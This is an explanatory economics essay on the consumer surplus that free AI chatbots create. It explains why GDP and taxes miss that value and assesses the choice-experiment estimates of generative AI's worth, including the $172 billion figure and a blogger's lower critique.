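# Measuring and taxing AI-created value that never appears in market prices

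## Consumer surplus, GDP and what governments can tax

Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for something, minus what they do pay. It has become important in discussions of artificial intelligence because many people use AI chatbots and writing tools for free or for a small monthly fee. Any value the tools have to them beyond the fee is consumer surplus. This surplus never becomes a company's revenue or anyone's wages, so it is not counted in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, or in the amounts that governments tax.

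Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would collect money, through a tax or public ownership of AI companies, and pay it out as cash or services. They can only collect money that changes hands, so they cannot capture AI-created value that never appears in market prices.

### Three users of one chatbot

Suppose three people use the same free chatbot. A retired man uses it for help with crosswords and would pay at most $2 a month to keep it. A student would pay up to $15. A woman who looks after her disabled father uses it every day to deal with insurers, pharmacies and benefit forms, and would pay up to $300. These maximum amounts are their willingness to pay (WTP). Because the chatbot is free, each person's consumer surplus equals their WTP, and the total is $317 a month. The average is about $106, the median is $15, and the carer receives 95% of the total.

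If the provider charges $20, the carer pays and still comes out $280 ahead, but the other two users leave. Users lose $37 of surplus, of which $20 goes to the provider and $17 is lost altogether. A tax that raised the price from zero to $20 would do the same damage. Economists call the $17, less whatever the provider saves by serving fewer people, a deadweight loss.

Producer surplus is what sellers receive above the least they would have accepted. Suppose the chatbot is free again, each user costs the provider $1 a month in computing, and advertisers pay $1.50 a month to reach each one. The provider's monthly surplus is then 50 cents per user, or $1.50 for all three. Profit also accounts for the large sum the provider spent training the model before it had any users, so the provider can earn a producer surplus every month and still report a loss.

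One can also ask the carer for the least she would take to give up the chatbot, her willingness to accept (WTA), instead of the most she would pay for it (WTP). She may well say $500, since her bank balance limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) note in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* that WTP is typically lower than WTA and that the gap can be very large for free digital goods. People have never paid for these goods, and some name a low price to protest the idea of paying. "The value of a free chatbot" is therefore ambiguous unless one says which question the users answered.

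### What GDP records of a free service

GDP adds up spending on final goods and services by households, businesses and government, plus exports and minus imports. It excludes whatever a firm buys and uses up in making something else, because the price of the finished product already covers it. GDP also leaves out the $317, though it includes several flows of money around the chatbot.

GDP includes an AI provider's investment, even if no sale to a user follows. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, class the computing that a company buys to train a new model as research and development, which the national accounts treat as investment. In an example from Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a telecommunications company builds an AI customer-service program for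 its own use, with $50 of research and $50 of software, and GDP rises by $100. Data centers and servers also count as investment, but statisticians subtract the imported part. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualized US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before imports were subtracted, and about 0.3 points after.

Subscriptions are simpler. A person who buys a $20 plan adds $20 to household consumption. When a business buys the same plan for its staff, the $20 is an intermediate input, so GDP includes it only indirectly, through the value of what the business sells. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software designer pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. GDP is $100, with $25 contributed by the AI company and $75 by the designer.

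Services funded by advertising enter GDP by the least direct route, through the prices of the advertised products. National accountants first dealt with such services in the 1950s, with commercial television, and Reinsdorf and Ribarsky's *Treatment of "Free" Digital Products in the "Core" National Accounts* applies the same approach to digital platforms. The platform sells advertising, the advertiser recovers the cost in the price of its own product, and households pay that price. In the example, the three users' chatbot enters GDP as $4.50 a month within the price of toothpaste or car insurance. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (the international rulebook for GDP), extends the reasoning to "freemium" products, whose free version exists to sell the paid one. The price of the paid version includes a mark-up that covers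 the cost of the free one.

On this view, GDP already counts all of the provider's output. Reinsdorf and Ribarsky suggest a way to check this. If statisticians were missing output, suppliers of free services would appear to produce less than their costs, but most of them show a surplus. A young chatbot company that loses money to win users fails this check. They reply that in a total as broad as GDP, the high profits of mature platforms make up for the losses of young ones. That is reasonable for a settled industry but less so for one where most companies are young and growing fast, and they concede that output is understated during rapid growth.

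Some national accountants consider GDP incomplete. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* starts from the position that GDP does not consistently include services whose price fails to reflect their cost. The working paper behind it, *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), treats free content as one side of a barter and adds a value for it.

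But the dispute is over the cost of supplying the service, or the advertising and marketing that pay for it, not over the $317. GDP leaves out consumer surplus on everything, priced or free. In an example from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a person who would pay $100 for a pair of shoes buys them for $70, and GDP counts the $70 but not the $30 surplus. A free service differs in having no price. Statisticians can track the price of shoes and adjust it for quality, so real GDP can rise as shoes get better or cheaper. For an advertising-funded platform, they measure growth by adjusting its advertising revenue for inflation, and that revenue may not change if the carer starts to use the chatbot twice as much.

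Another reason the accounts leave out her work at the kitchen table is that the rulebook excludes services households produce for themselves, apart from the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves. Filling in her father's forms used to take her a whole evening and now takes twenty minutes, but it has never counted towards GDP. The exclusion is deliberate, because including large flows that involve no money would make GDP less useful for tracking markets, which is its main purpose. The task team that reviewed free digital products for the new rulebook saw no need to change the core accounts and left the value of such products to optional supplementary tables.

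A free service can reduce measured output. If the student cancels a $12 grammar checker because the chatbot does the job, spending on grammar checkers drops by $12, though she writes as well as before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to music and encyclopedias, where free online services replaced discs and printed volumes, as examples of how an industry's revenue can shrink while its customers get more.

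### Why three taxes miss the $317

A tax base is what a government taxes, and nearly all tax bases in use today are flows of money. Income tax, for example, falls on receipts such as wages, profits and interest. The carer receives no money from the chatbot, so she has no income from it to declare.

Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on final consumption that governments collect at each stage of production, with credit for tax already paid. Because it is a percentage of the price, a free service generates no VAT. The sales taxes that American states use instead have the same limit. Even if the carer bought a $20 subscription, VAT at 20% would raise $4 and leave the other $280 of her gain untaxed. Governments can still collect some tax indirectly, through advertised goods such as the toothpaste. If advertisers pass on their $4.50 in prices, VAT at the same rate adds 90 cents.

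Profit tax falls on revenue minus costs. The three users bring in $4.50 of advertising revenue and cost $3 to serve, so a 25% tax on the remaining $1.50 yields about 38 cents, but only if the provider has no losses to set against it. If the provider books its profit in another country, the users' own government gets none of the 38 cents. Without advertising, the government collects nothing on the value of the free service, and the provider can deduct the $3 as a cost of attracting customers, which reduces the tax on its other profits by 75 cents.

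Leaving aside taxes on the provider's staff, the government collects a total of about $1.28 a month from a service worth $317 to its users. The numbers are invented, and a different advertising rate would change them, but the gap would stay wide because each of the three taxes is based on what somebody paid.

### Four forms of gain

Gains from AI can reach people as free benefits or in other forms, and their tax treatment differs sharply depending on the form.

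| Form of the gain | Example | Taxes that reach it today |
|---|---|---|
| Provider profit | An AI company sells subscriptions for more than they cost it | Profit tax where the company books the profit, and taxes on dividends and capital gains |
| Higher earnings | A freelance translator finishes more jobs each month | Income tax and social contributions, then VAT or sales tax when she spends the money |
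| Lower prices | An accountant's fee falls from $200 to $150 | None on the saving itself; VAT or sales tax if the client spends the $50 on taxed goods |
| Free benefit or saved time | The carer gets her evening back | None |

Whether saved time produces tax revenue depends on how it is used. If the chatbot saves the carer ten hours a month and she spends them with her father, no tax is due. If she spends them on paid work at $30 an hour, she earns $300, and at a combined rate of 30% the government collects $90. If the provider charges her $20, then $20 of her untaxed surplus becomes company revenue. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds a case in which software companies include AI features in existing office programs without changing the price. Users work faster or better, but there is no new payment.

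Money that consumers save through lower prices is still taxed if they spend it on taxed goods. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues write in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that gains which reach consumers as lower prices or free services "escape the fiscal net altogether". That is true of free services but not always of lower prices. When the student spent $12 on the grammar checker, $2 of it was tax, at a VAT rate of 20%. She now spends the $12 at the cinema, which also brings in $2 of tax. She gets a film as well as her corrected essays, while VAT revenue stays the same. Revenue would rise only if her old purchase had been exempt, and it would fall if she put the money in the bank or spent it on something exempt.

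Ieong and colleagues are more worried about income shifting from wages to profits. Most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, tax wages more heavily than profits. When AI displaces a worker, income moves from wages to profits, or to a company abroad. In the researchers' simulations, an average OECD country's revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower.

### How much of the gain innovators have kept

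How much a government can collect depends on how gains divide between the companies that innovate and everyone else. The figure economists cite most often comes from William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. According to the summary in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus set out to determine the role of innovation in total profits. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those a firm earns because it innovated, beyond a normal return on its capital.

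In Nordhaus's simple model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and the innovator at first keeps part of the saving as a wider profit margin. Rivals then copy the innovation, so prices fall and the margin shrinks. The extra profit in the economy should therefore depend on how fast productivity grows, how much of each saving innovators keep at first, and how quickly they lose it. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, and estimated that innovators start with about 7% of the saving and lose about 20% of that share each year. If an innovation saves $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while buyers keep saving for as long as the method stays in use. He estimated that innovators keep 2.2% of the savings over an innovation's whole life. In *Measuring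 the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis puts the split at roughly 97% for consumers and 3% for firms. His early estimate for generative AI puts the users' share at about 93% in 2024.

The 2.2% is much less certain than its precision suggests. Nordhaus could not observe innovators' profits directly, so he inferred them from totals for the whole economy. The result depends on what one assumes is a normal return, and the 20% was his own judgment. He measured the total gain as all productivity growth, including gains from public research and practice that no company could have kept, which lowers the innovators' estimated share. But official productivity figures leave out most of the value of free services, which raises the estimated share.

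Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over half a century and thousands of industries, and AI may not resemble the average. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the AI hardware business as oligopolies with high margins and substantial barriers to entry. Nordhaus's model implies that innovators keep more of the value for longer when rivals cannot copy them quickly. I would not be surprised if the share kept by AI innovators were several times his estimate.

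Even if innovators kept several times that share, most of the gain would go to others. By Nordhaus's estimate, an innovation worth $100 to society leaves its maker $2.20 of extra profit. A 25% tax on that profit raises 55 cents, and a 100% tax would raise $2.20. Governments can tax some of the other $97.80, because part of it arrives as higher earnings and part as lower prices, which leave people with money to spend on taxed goods. The rest, like the carer's $300, involves no payment. If most of the gain from AI goes to users, and much of it involves no payment, how much can a redistribution scheme collect?

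## How choice experiments value a free service

Economists usually estimate what a product is worth to its buyers from how much they buy at different prices. A free service's price is always zero, so sales records cannot show that the carer would pay $300 for her chatbot. In a choice experiment, researchers instead offer people options at randomly varied prices and infer value from what they choose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the simplest form, a single yes-or-no question, in a 2019 paper to value Facebook, search engines and other online services. Surveys of AI users now follow the same procedure.

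### From yes-or-no answers to a dollar figure

A researcher draws a price at random from a short list and asks a user whether they would give up the service for a month in exchange for that sum. An open question, such as "what is the least you would take?", would get more information from each person, but people are not used to setting prices and may see some advantage in hiding what they think. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead ask each person for a single yes or no, and make up for the lost detail by surveying thousands of people. Because the prices are assigned at random, the people offered $5 resemble the people offered $80, and any systematic difference between their answers comes from the money.

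Suppose a researcher puts the question to 600 chatbot users, 200 at each of three prices. At $5, 80% of them keep the chatbot. At $20 half do, and at $80 only 20% do. She then fits a logit curve, an S-shaped curve for the share of people who accept an offer of p dollars. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, write it as

share accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

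α determines the share who accept $1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and β measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The formula uses the logarithm of the price because five extra dollars sway more people at $5 than at $80. In the example, α = −3.0 and β = 1 fit the answers, and the share who keep the chatbot simplifies to 20 / (20 + p).

The median WTA is the price at which half the users accept. At that price α + β ln p equals zero, so

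median WTA = e^(−α/β)

which is $20 here. The mean takes a little more work. A user who wants at least $30 keeps the chatbot at every price below $30, and so adds $30 to the area under the curve of people who keep it. Averaged over all users, that area is the mean:

mean WTA = ∫ (share keeping the service at price p) dp, from 0 to a cap

The cap is the price at which the researcher stops adding, normally the highest price in the survey. In the example, the area equals 20 × ln(1 + cap/20), or $65 with a cap of $500 and $79 with a cap of $1,000. The area grows without limit as the cap rises, as it does whenever β is 1 or less.

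To get a national total, the researcher multiplies the mean WTP by the number of users, and by twelve if the question was about one month. Using the median instead can give the wrong total. The retired man, the student and the carer have a median WTP of $15, which multiplied by three gives $45, but their combined WTP is $317.

### Facebook, with money at stake

In the summers of 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,885 adult American Facebook users through a commercial survey panel, with quotas for gender, age and region. They screened out anyone who claimed to use an online service that did not exist. Each person saw one of twelve prices, from $1 to $1,000, for giving up Facebook for a month.

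The researchers carried out some of the choices. They told respondents that they would pick one in every 200 at random. Anyone picked who had agreed to leave would get the cash at the end of the month, once the researchers had checked that the account stayed idle. This made the survey incentive-compatible, meaning that a truthful answer was in the respondent's interest. A user who valued a month of access at $30 and refused $50 would risk missing a $20 gain.

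The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals run from $32 to $72 and from $27 to $52, so the drop may be due to chance. The researchers estimate that measuring the median to within $10 would take about 6,000 people. The pattern of answers still looks sensible. People who spent more hours on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money, and people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less.

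The mean would have been much less reliable than the median because it depends on the cap placed on valuations. The fitted curve for 2016 (α = −1.2, β = 0.309) is so flat that 28% of users would still turn down $1,000. The mean is therefore about $200 with a cap of $500 and about $350 with a cap of $1,000, while the median is $48 with either cap.

Careless answers also push the mean up. Someone who clicks at random turns down $1,000 as often as $1, and so appears to value Facebook very highly. When the researchers replaced 800 of 1,500 real answers with random ones, the median fell only from $48 to $46, but the mean rose from $350 to $431, so they reported only medians. Medians work for comparing services, but estimating a total value in billions of dollars requires a mean.

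To check the yes-or-no method, the researchers ran a lottery with 139 students in a European laboratory. Each student named the least they would take to leave Facebook for a month, and the researchers then drew a price at random. Students whose figure was below that price left Facebook and received the drawn price, while those whose figure was above it kept Facebook and got nothing. A student's figure decides only whether the deal goes ahead, not how much it pays, so students gain nothing by exaggerating. The lottery gave much the same demand curve as the yes-or-no question put to 356 others in the same laboratory, although fewer lottery players would leave for very small sums.

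### Search, email, maps and five other categories

To cover more services, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google Surveys, which shows short questions to people who want to read premium articles online and costs as little as 10 cents per answer. They asked about losing a whole category of services, such as every search engine, for a year. They collected 64,940 answers over the two summers, this time with no money at stake.

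| Category | Median WTA per year, 2016 | Median WTA per year, 2017 | 95% confidence interval, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240 to $432 |
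| Music | $140 | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 | $114 to $210 |

For comparison, the median person in a similar survey wanted $44 to go a year without breakfast cereal.

The researchers suggest that people value search and email so highly partly because many need them at work. A bookkeeper who would lose clients without email will ask for at least the lost fees to give it up, and those fees are already counted in GDP and taxed. The $8,414 therefore combines a benefit missing from official statistics with income that is already recorded, and the survey cannot separate the two.

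To test the ordering, the researchers also showed 503 people three options at a time, such as a year without online maps, a year without television and a year on $500 less pay, and asked which was best and which was worst. The resulting values correlated closely with the yes-or-no results (0.911, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the dollar amounts were very different. In this exercise, a year of internet access was worth about $9,700, little more than half of the yes-or-no survey's value for search engines alone. People's answers seem to be much more consistent about which services matter most than about how many dollars they are worth.

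### Paying to keep a service or being paid to leave

Part of that gap comes from the difference between WTP and WTA. The ranking exercise described money as lost pay, which is closer to WTP. Take a person with income y, and let U stand for how well off they are. Their WTP is the payment C, and their WTA the compensation E, for which

U(service, y − C) = U(no service, y)

U(service, y) = U(no service, y + E)

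According to the World Happiness Report (2026), WTA is about twice WTP in many experiments because people value a thing more once they regard it as theirs. Psychologists and economists call this the endowment effect. Textbook theory, by contrast, predicts that C and E are nearly equal when both are small relative to income.

The gap is much larger for social media. In a pilot experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the median person would pay $1 for a month of Facebook but wanted $59 to give it up. Sunstein treats the $1 as a protest answer rather than a real valuation in *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?* (2018). A national survey in his *Willingness to Pay to Use Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Instagram, Snapchat, and More* (2018) found the same kind of disparity for other platforms.

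Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask for willingness to accept (WTA) because users already have the service for free. That is reasonable for valuing what people would lose, but forecasting revenue from a charge on users requires willingness to pay (WTP), even if it looks low. A user who would want $59 to leave Facebook may still refuse to pay a $5 monthly fee. People who object to being charged may distort a survey's results, but they could also refuse to subscribe.

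### One service or the whole category

Adding up the separate values of services that substitute for one another understates what they are worth as a group. Suppose a student would pay $15 a month to have either of two similar chatbots and does not care which. She would truthfully say that each one alone is worth nothing to her, because she could use the other, but that the two together are worth $15. This is one reason to ask people about all search engines and not just Google. Even that question can understate the value, since people can also replace a search engine with a chatbot.

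Services that people use together cause the opposite error. The carer finds a late-opening pharmacy with a search engine and gets there with a map. She cannot make the trip without both, so she counts the trip's full value when asked about search and again when asked about maps. The eight medians for 2017 add up to $32,252 a year, and nobody knows how much of that is double counting, or how much a respondent would want for losing all eight services at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the total is close to an independent estimate for all digital services, based on device prices and data use. The agreement is reassuring, though errors in opposite directions could also produce it.

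### One month or one year

Most people can go without a service for a month more easily than for a year, since they can postpone things or borrow a friend's account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with real stakes on 1,499 people, some of whom did not use Facebook. The median value was $3.92 for one week, $10.53 for two weeks and $17.61 for a month. They read this as evidence that value grows faster than the length of time without the service. The evidence is weak, because a month is about 4.3 weeks and the monthly figure is 4.5 times the weekly one.

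They then offered another 5,021 people a hypothetical $50 and varied only the length of the break, from an hour to a year. According to their fitted curve, 16% would refuse the $50 for a day without Facebook, 29% for a month and 51% for a year. A year is 365 times as long as a day, so respondents reacted to the length of the break, but far less than one would expect if they were carefully pricing each day. Multiplying a monthly value by twelve could be too low if a full year without Facebook is worse than twelve separate months without it, but people asked directly about a year may hardly take its length into account.

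### Real or hypothetical stakes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the same question to 2,885 people whose choices might be enforced and 2,878 others with nothing at stake. The hypothetical medians were $13.80 in 2016 and $9.18 in 2017, and the medians with real stakes were 3.5 and 4.1 times as high. The two groups answered alike at $1, but their answers diverged as the offers grew. It is easier to agree to give up Facebook for $50 when you won't have to do it. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for this difference between what people say and what they do when their choices have consequences.

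If the bias works the same way for other services, the figures for the eight categories are too low. But evidence from one platform is a weak basis for correcting them. Multiplying the value of search engines by 3.5 gives $61,000 a year for the median person, which is hard to believe.

The researchers respond by trusting changes over time more than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. Facebook's estimated value fell between 2016 and 2017 in both surveys, by 22% in the one with real stakes and 33% in the one without. But the confidence intervals are so wide that two falls in the same direction are weak evidence.

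A study's design can easily affect the result more than the value being measured does. Facebook alone was worth $453 a year ($37.76 a month) to its median user in 2017, yet the median for all social media, which includes Facebook and so cannot be worth less, was $322. The larger figure came from Facebook users with money at stake, and the smaller one from internet users in general answering a hypothetical question. The gap is larger for messaging. Students in the European laboratory, also with real stakes, wanted a median of €536 to go one month without WhatsApp, which they used to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. The Americans on Google Surveys would have given up every messaging service for a year for $155.

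### Whether a high valuation means a benefit

Choice experiments assume that people who demand $50 to give something up are about $50 better off for having it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this assumption with a randomized trial in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and held less polarized political views.

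After the trial they used Facebook less and valued it less. This is a problem for choice experiments, which rely on people knowing what they would miss. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. They did not find that Facebook was worthless to its users, and a well-being score can easily overlook losses such as the drop in news knowledge. *Valuing Facebook* (Sunstein, 2019) suggests more generally that social media may be "Wasting Time Goods", which people spend hours on but, on reflection, would not pay for.

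A user can also be perfectly well informed, demand $50 to leave, and still wish that the service had never existed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such people among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Their argument turns on what each person compares the service with. Let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using a free platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what the student gets from staying off while they stay on. A standard choice experiment measures

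individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

If being left out is unpleasant, u(0, X) is negative, and subtracting a negative number makes the surplus larger. To learn whether the student gains from the platform's existence, one has to compare using it with a world in which nobody does:

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

In 2023, the researchers used real money to measure how users valued a four-week break from each platform, both on their own and together with other students. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. The researchers then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the respondent's university, including the respondent's. Respondents could either ask to be paid for this or pay to make it happen. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6 for everyone to leave. Adding the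 two TikTok amounts shows that, for the average user, being the only one off TikTok for four weeks is $79 worse than everyone being off it.

Users' answers varied considerably around the averages. Sixty percent of the TikTok users would pay for a collective exit, compared with 46% of the Instagram users, and the median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 to agree to one. Among users who would rather live without a platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. A third of the TikTok users in this group mentioned addiction.

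To test whether students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps. The value again fell when everyone would stop using the apps, but it stayed large and positive, since one driver's use of a map app does little harm to drivers without one.

Several things weaken the result. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users invited agreed to take part, and those who refused were probably fonder of the platforms. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The collective exit depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. That never happened, and respondents in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that share at about 45%. A plain hypothetical question also reversed the ranking of the two platforms, with only 33% of the TikTok users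 saying they would prefer a world without TikTok. The exact dollar amounts deserve little trust. There is much better evidence that at least a large minority of users would welcome a joint exit from a platform they won't leave on their own, since both the paid choices and the plain question show this.

Defenders of choice experiments can accept most of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they measure value to the individual over a set period, which may differ from value to society, as it may for anything people buy in a shop. GDP also counts a harmful product at its full price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that researchers can reword the question, for instance by spelling out the harm to others, and see how the answers change. Bursztyn and colleagues did nearly this. Their evidence against the standard figure comes from another choice experiment with a different alternative, so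 it is hard to read as an argument against choice experiments themselves.

Sunstein (2025) argues in *Willingness To Pay* that willingness to pay and willingness to accept seem to be the most workable guides to welfare available, even though people may lack information or misjudge how they will feel. *Valuing free goods*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers a more modest defense. It treats a high figure for Facebook as a sign of strong demand and leaves open whether Facebook is good for people on net.

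Whether the standard question suits chatbots may depend on the use. A chatbot helps the carer fill in forms just as well whether or not her neighbors have one, so the standard question suits her case. The student's case is less clear. If all her classmates polish their essays with a chatbot, she may want $15 to give hers up alone but still be glad if the whole class stopped.

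## What generative AI is worth to its users

The best-known estimate of generative AI's value to its American users is $172 billion a year, from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked chatbot users the kind of yes-or-no question they had earlier asked about Facebook. The same survey can also yield $16 billion or $280 billion, depending mostly on how one treats a small group of users who turn down very large sums to give up chatbots.

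### Two surveys and an update

The researchers asked AI users whether they would give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven amounts: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The question was hypothetical, so nobody who said yes had to stop using AI.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The analysis covers 1,491 respondents in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Anyone who had used generative AI at least once or twice could take part, though 44% of the 2026 sample called themselves regular users.

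| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, and a smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024 produced a median of $0.52. The median user's valuation seems to have risen quickly from almost nothing, though the exact starting point is unclear.

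The amount subscribers say they would accept to give up a chatbot should already be net of its price. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her. Giving it up would save her the $20, so $30 would be enough to leave her no worse off. That $30 is her consumer surplus. An employee who values the chatbot equally but whose firm pays for it would save nothing by giving it up, so she would ask for the full $50.

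After surveying another 2,000 people in July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the surplus at $183 billion a year, 58% more than in July 2025. Most of the rise up to March came from higher valuations. The higher mean would have added about $31 billion if the number of users hadn't changed, and the extra users would have added about $19 billion at the old mean. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from the two together. After March the average valuation fell slightly but the total still rose by 6%, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6%.

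### How the $172 billion is built

The total is a simple product:

$124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

To estimate the number of users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the share of adults who use generative AI, 56%, from a separate national survey and apply it to the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64. This makes the total too low because it leaves out users aged 65 or over.

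The sample may instead make the total too high. People who answer online surveys for money probably use computers more than most, as the researchers acknowledge. The outside adoption data that they think reduce this problem show only how many people use AI, not how heavily they use it, and frequency of use is the strongest predictor of valuation in the survey. The median regular user wants about $37 a month more than the median infrequent user. If occasional users make up a larger share of the 115 million than of the Prolific sample, $124.50 is too high for the 115 million.

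The wording of the question raises a smaller doubt. The paper's main text refers to giving up "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix says "any AI tool". A respondent who took this to mean one tool of their choice would ask for less compensation, because they could switch to another.

### The users who refuse $500

The mean is almost eleven times the median, so a minority of users must account for most of the total. Calculating how much the total depends on them requires the fitted curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not print the curve's two parameters, but the published mean and median are enough to recover them. The figures in the rest of this subsection are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper itself.

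With a median of $11.48, the share of users who keep AI when offered p dollars is

share keeping = 1 / (1 + (p / 11.48)^β)

The area under this curve up to $500, the highest price in the survey, matches the published mean of $124.50 when the slope β is about 0.41. That slope implies that acceptance rises by 8.5 percentage points, on average, when the logarithm of the price rises by one, which is close to the 8.7 points in a regression table in the paper.

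| Monthly offer | Share of users who keep AI, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The curve is very flat. About a quarter of users would give up every AI tool for a month for one dollar, while almost a fifth would not do it for $500. Because the slope is below 1, the area under the curve has no upper limit. Counting valuations up to $1,000 a month would give a mean of $202 and a total of $279 billion, while a limit of $200 would give a mean of $65 and a total of $89 billion. The $500 limit is reasonable, since the survey offered nothing higher, but it affects the estimate as much as the responses do.

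Almost half of the $124.50 comes from the range between $200 and $500, where the survey tested no prices and the curve fits badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused the $500 offer, while the curve gives 18%. If the survey assigned the seven prices evenly, about 270 people saw that offer and about 33 refused it. Allowing for chance, the true share would typically be between 8% and 16%, so the curve probably overstates how many people would refuse the highest offers. A curve with the same median that passes through 12% at $500 has a mean of $100 and gives a total of $138 billion.

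Using the median, as the researchers did for Facebook, would avoid the problem and give a total of $16 billion a year ($11.48 a month times the number of users times twelve), but it assumes that the 12% who refused $500 value AI no more than the median user does. If their answers are accurate, each of them values AI at $500 a month or more. That averages at least $60 a month across all users, or $83 billion a year in total, without counting any value to the other 88%. The $16 billion estimate can therefore be right only if most of those refusals are not genuine valuations.

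Careless answers can inflate the mean, as the Facebook study showed, but the researchers guarded against them. They added a fictitious AI model to the list of products, and nobody selected it. They also included an explicit attention check, which 99.7% of respondents passed. Some respondents may still have refused the offer because they disliked the idea or did not believe the offer.

Work may matter more because, as with search and email, people who need AI to earn a living may ask for the income they would lose, which GDP already includes. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for their jobs, and 12% say that it supports more than half of their work. This group probably overlaps with the 12% who refuse $500, though the paper doesn't show that it does, and an exact match is unlikely. To the extent that the groups overlap, the total includes earnings as well as free benefits.

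### A critic's $25 billion

In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 argues that the Stanford-led team's total is five to ten times too high, and proposes about $25 billion, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion. The post corrects for the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP), free substitutes, work use and outliers.

The first of these is the strongest. Consumer surplus is defined by what people would pay for a service, but the survey asked what they would accept to give it up. The blogger cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell in which willingness to accept averages about seven times willingness to pay. Dividing $172 billion by seven gives about $25 billion, while the ratio of two that the World Happiness Report describes as typical gives $86 billion. Both ratios come from studies of other goods, and the Facebook experiments suggest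 that the gap can be far larger for a service people have never paid for.

The correction for substitutes is harder to defend. The blogger halves the estimate because people without ChatGPT could turn to Google Search, Wikipedia or a rival model. But respondents who give up AI for a month keep Google Search and Wikipedia, so a sensible respondent would already have allowed for them. Someone who has agreed to give up all AI models can't turn to a rival one. The phrase "any AI tool" is ambiguous, but a respondent who thought it left rival models available would have given a lower figure.

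Replacing the mean with the median is a mistake for a national total. It also overlaps with the first correction, because people with a very high WTA and a modest WTP are a large part of why the mean is so high. The first correction alone lowers the total to about $25 billion, which is the blogger's result, so all four together should have given a much lower figure. The $25 billion is best read as the WTP figure at a ratio of seven, and on that basis it is a serious possibility.

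### What the providers earn

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion figure with $14.2 billion of revenue and conclude that users receive most of the gain. They describe the $14.2 billion as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025, and treat it as an upper limit on US consumer revenue.

The press release they cite, from the market research company Gartner (2025), instead forecast in July 2025 that buyers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models that year. It does not separate consumers from businesses, and the analyst quoted in it talks about spending by organizations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put 2025 spending in the same categories at $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026.

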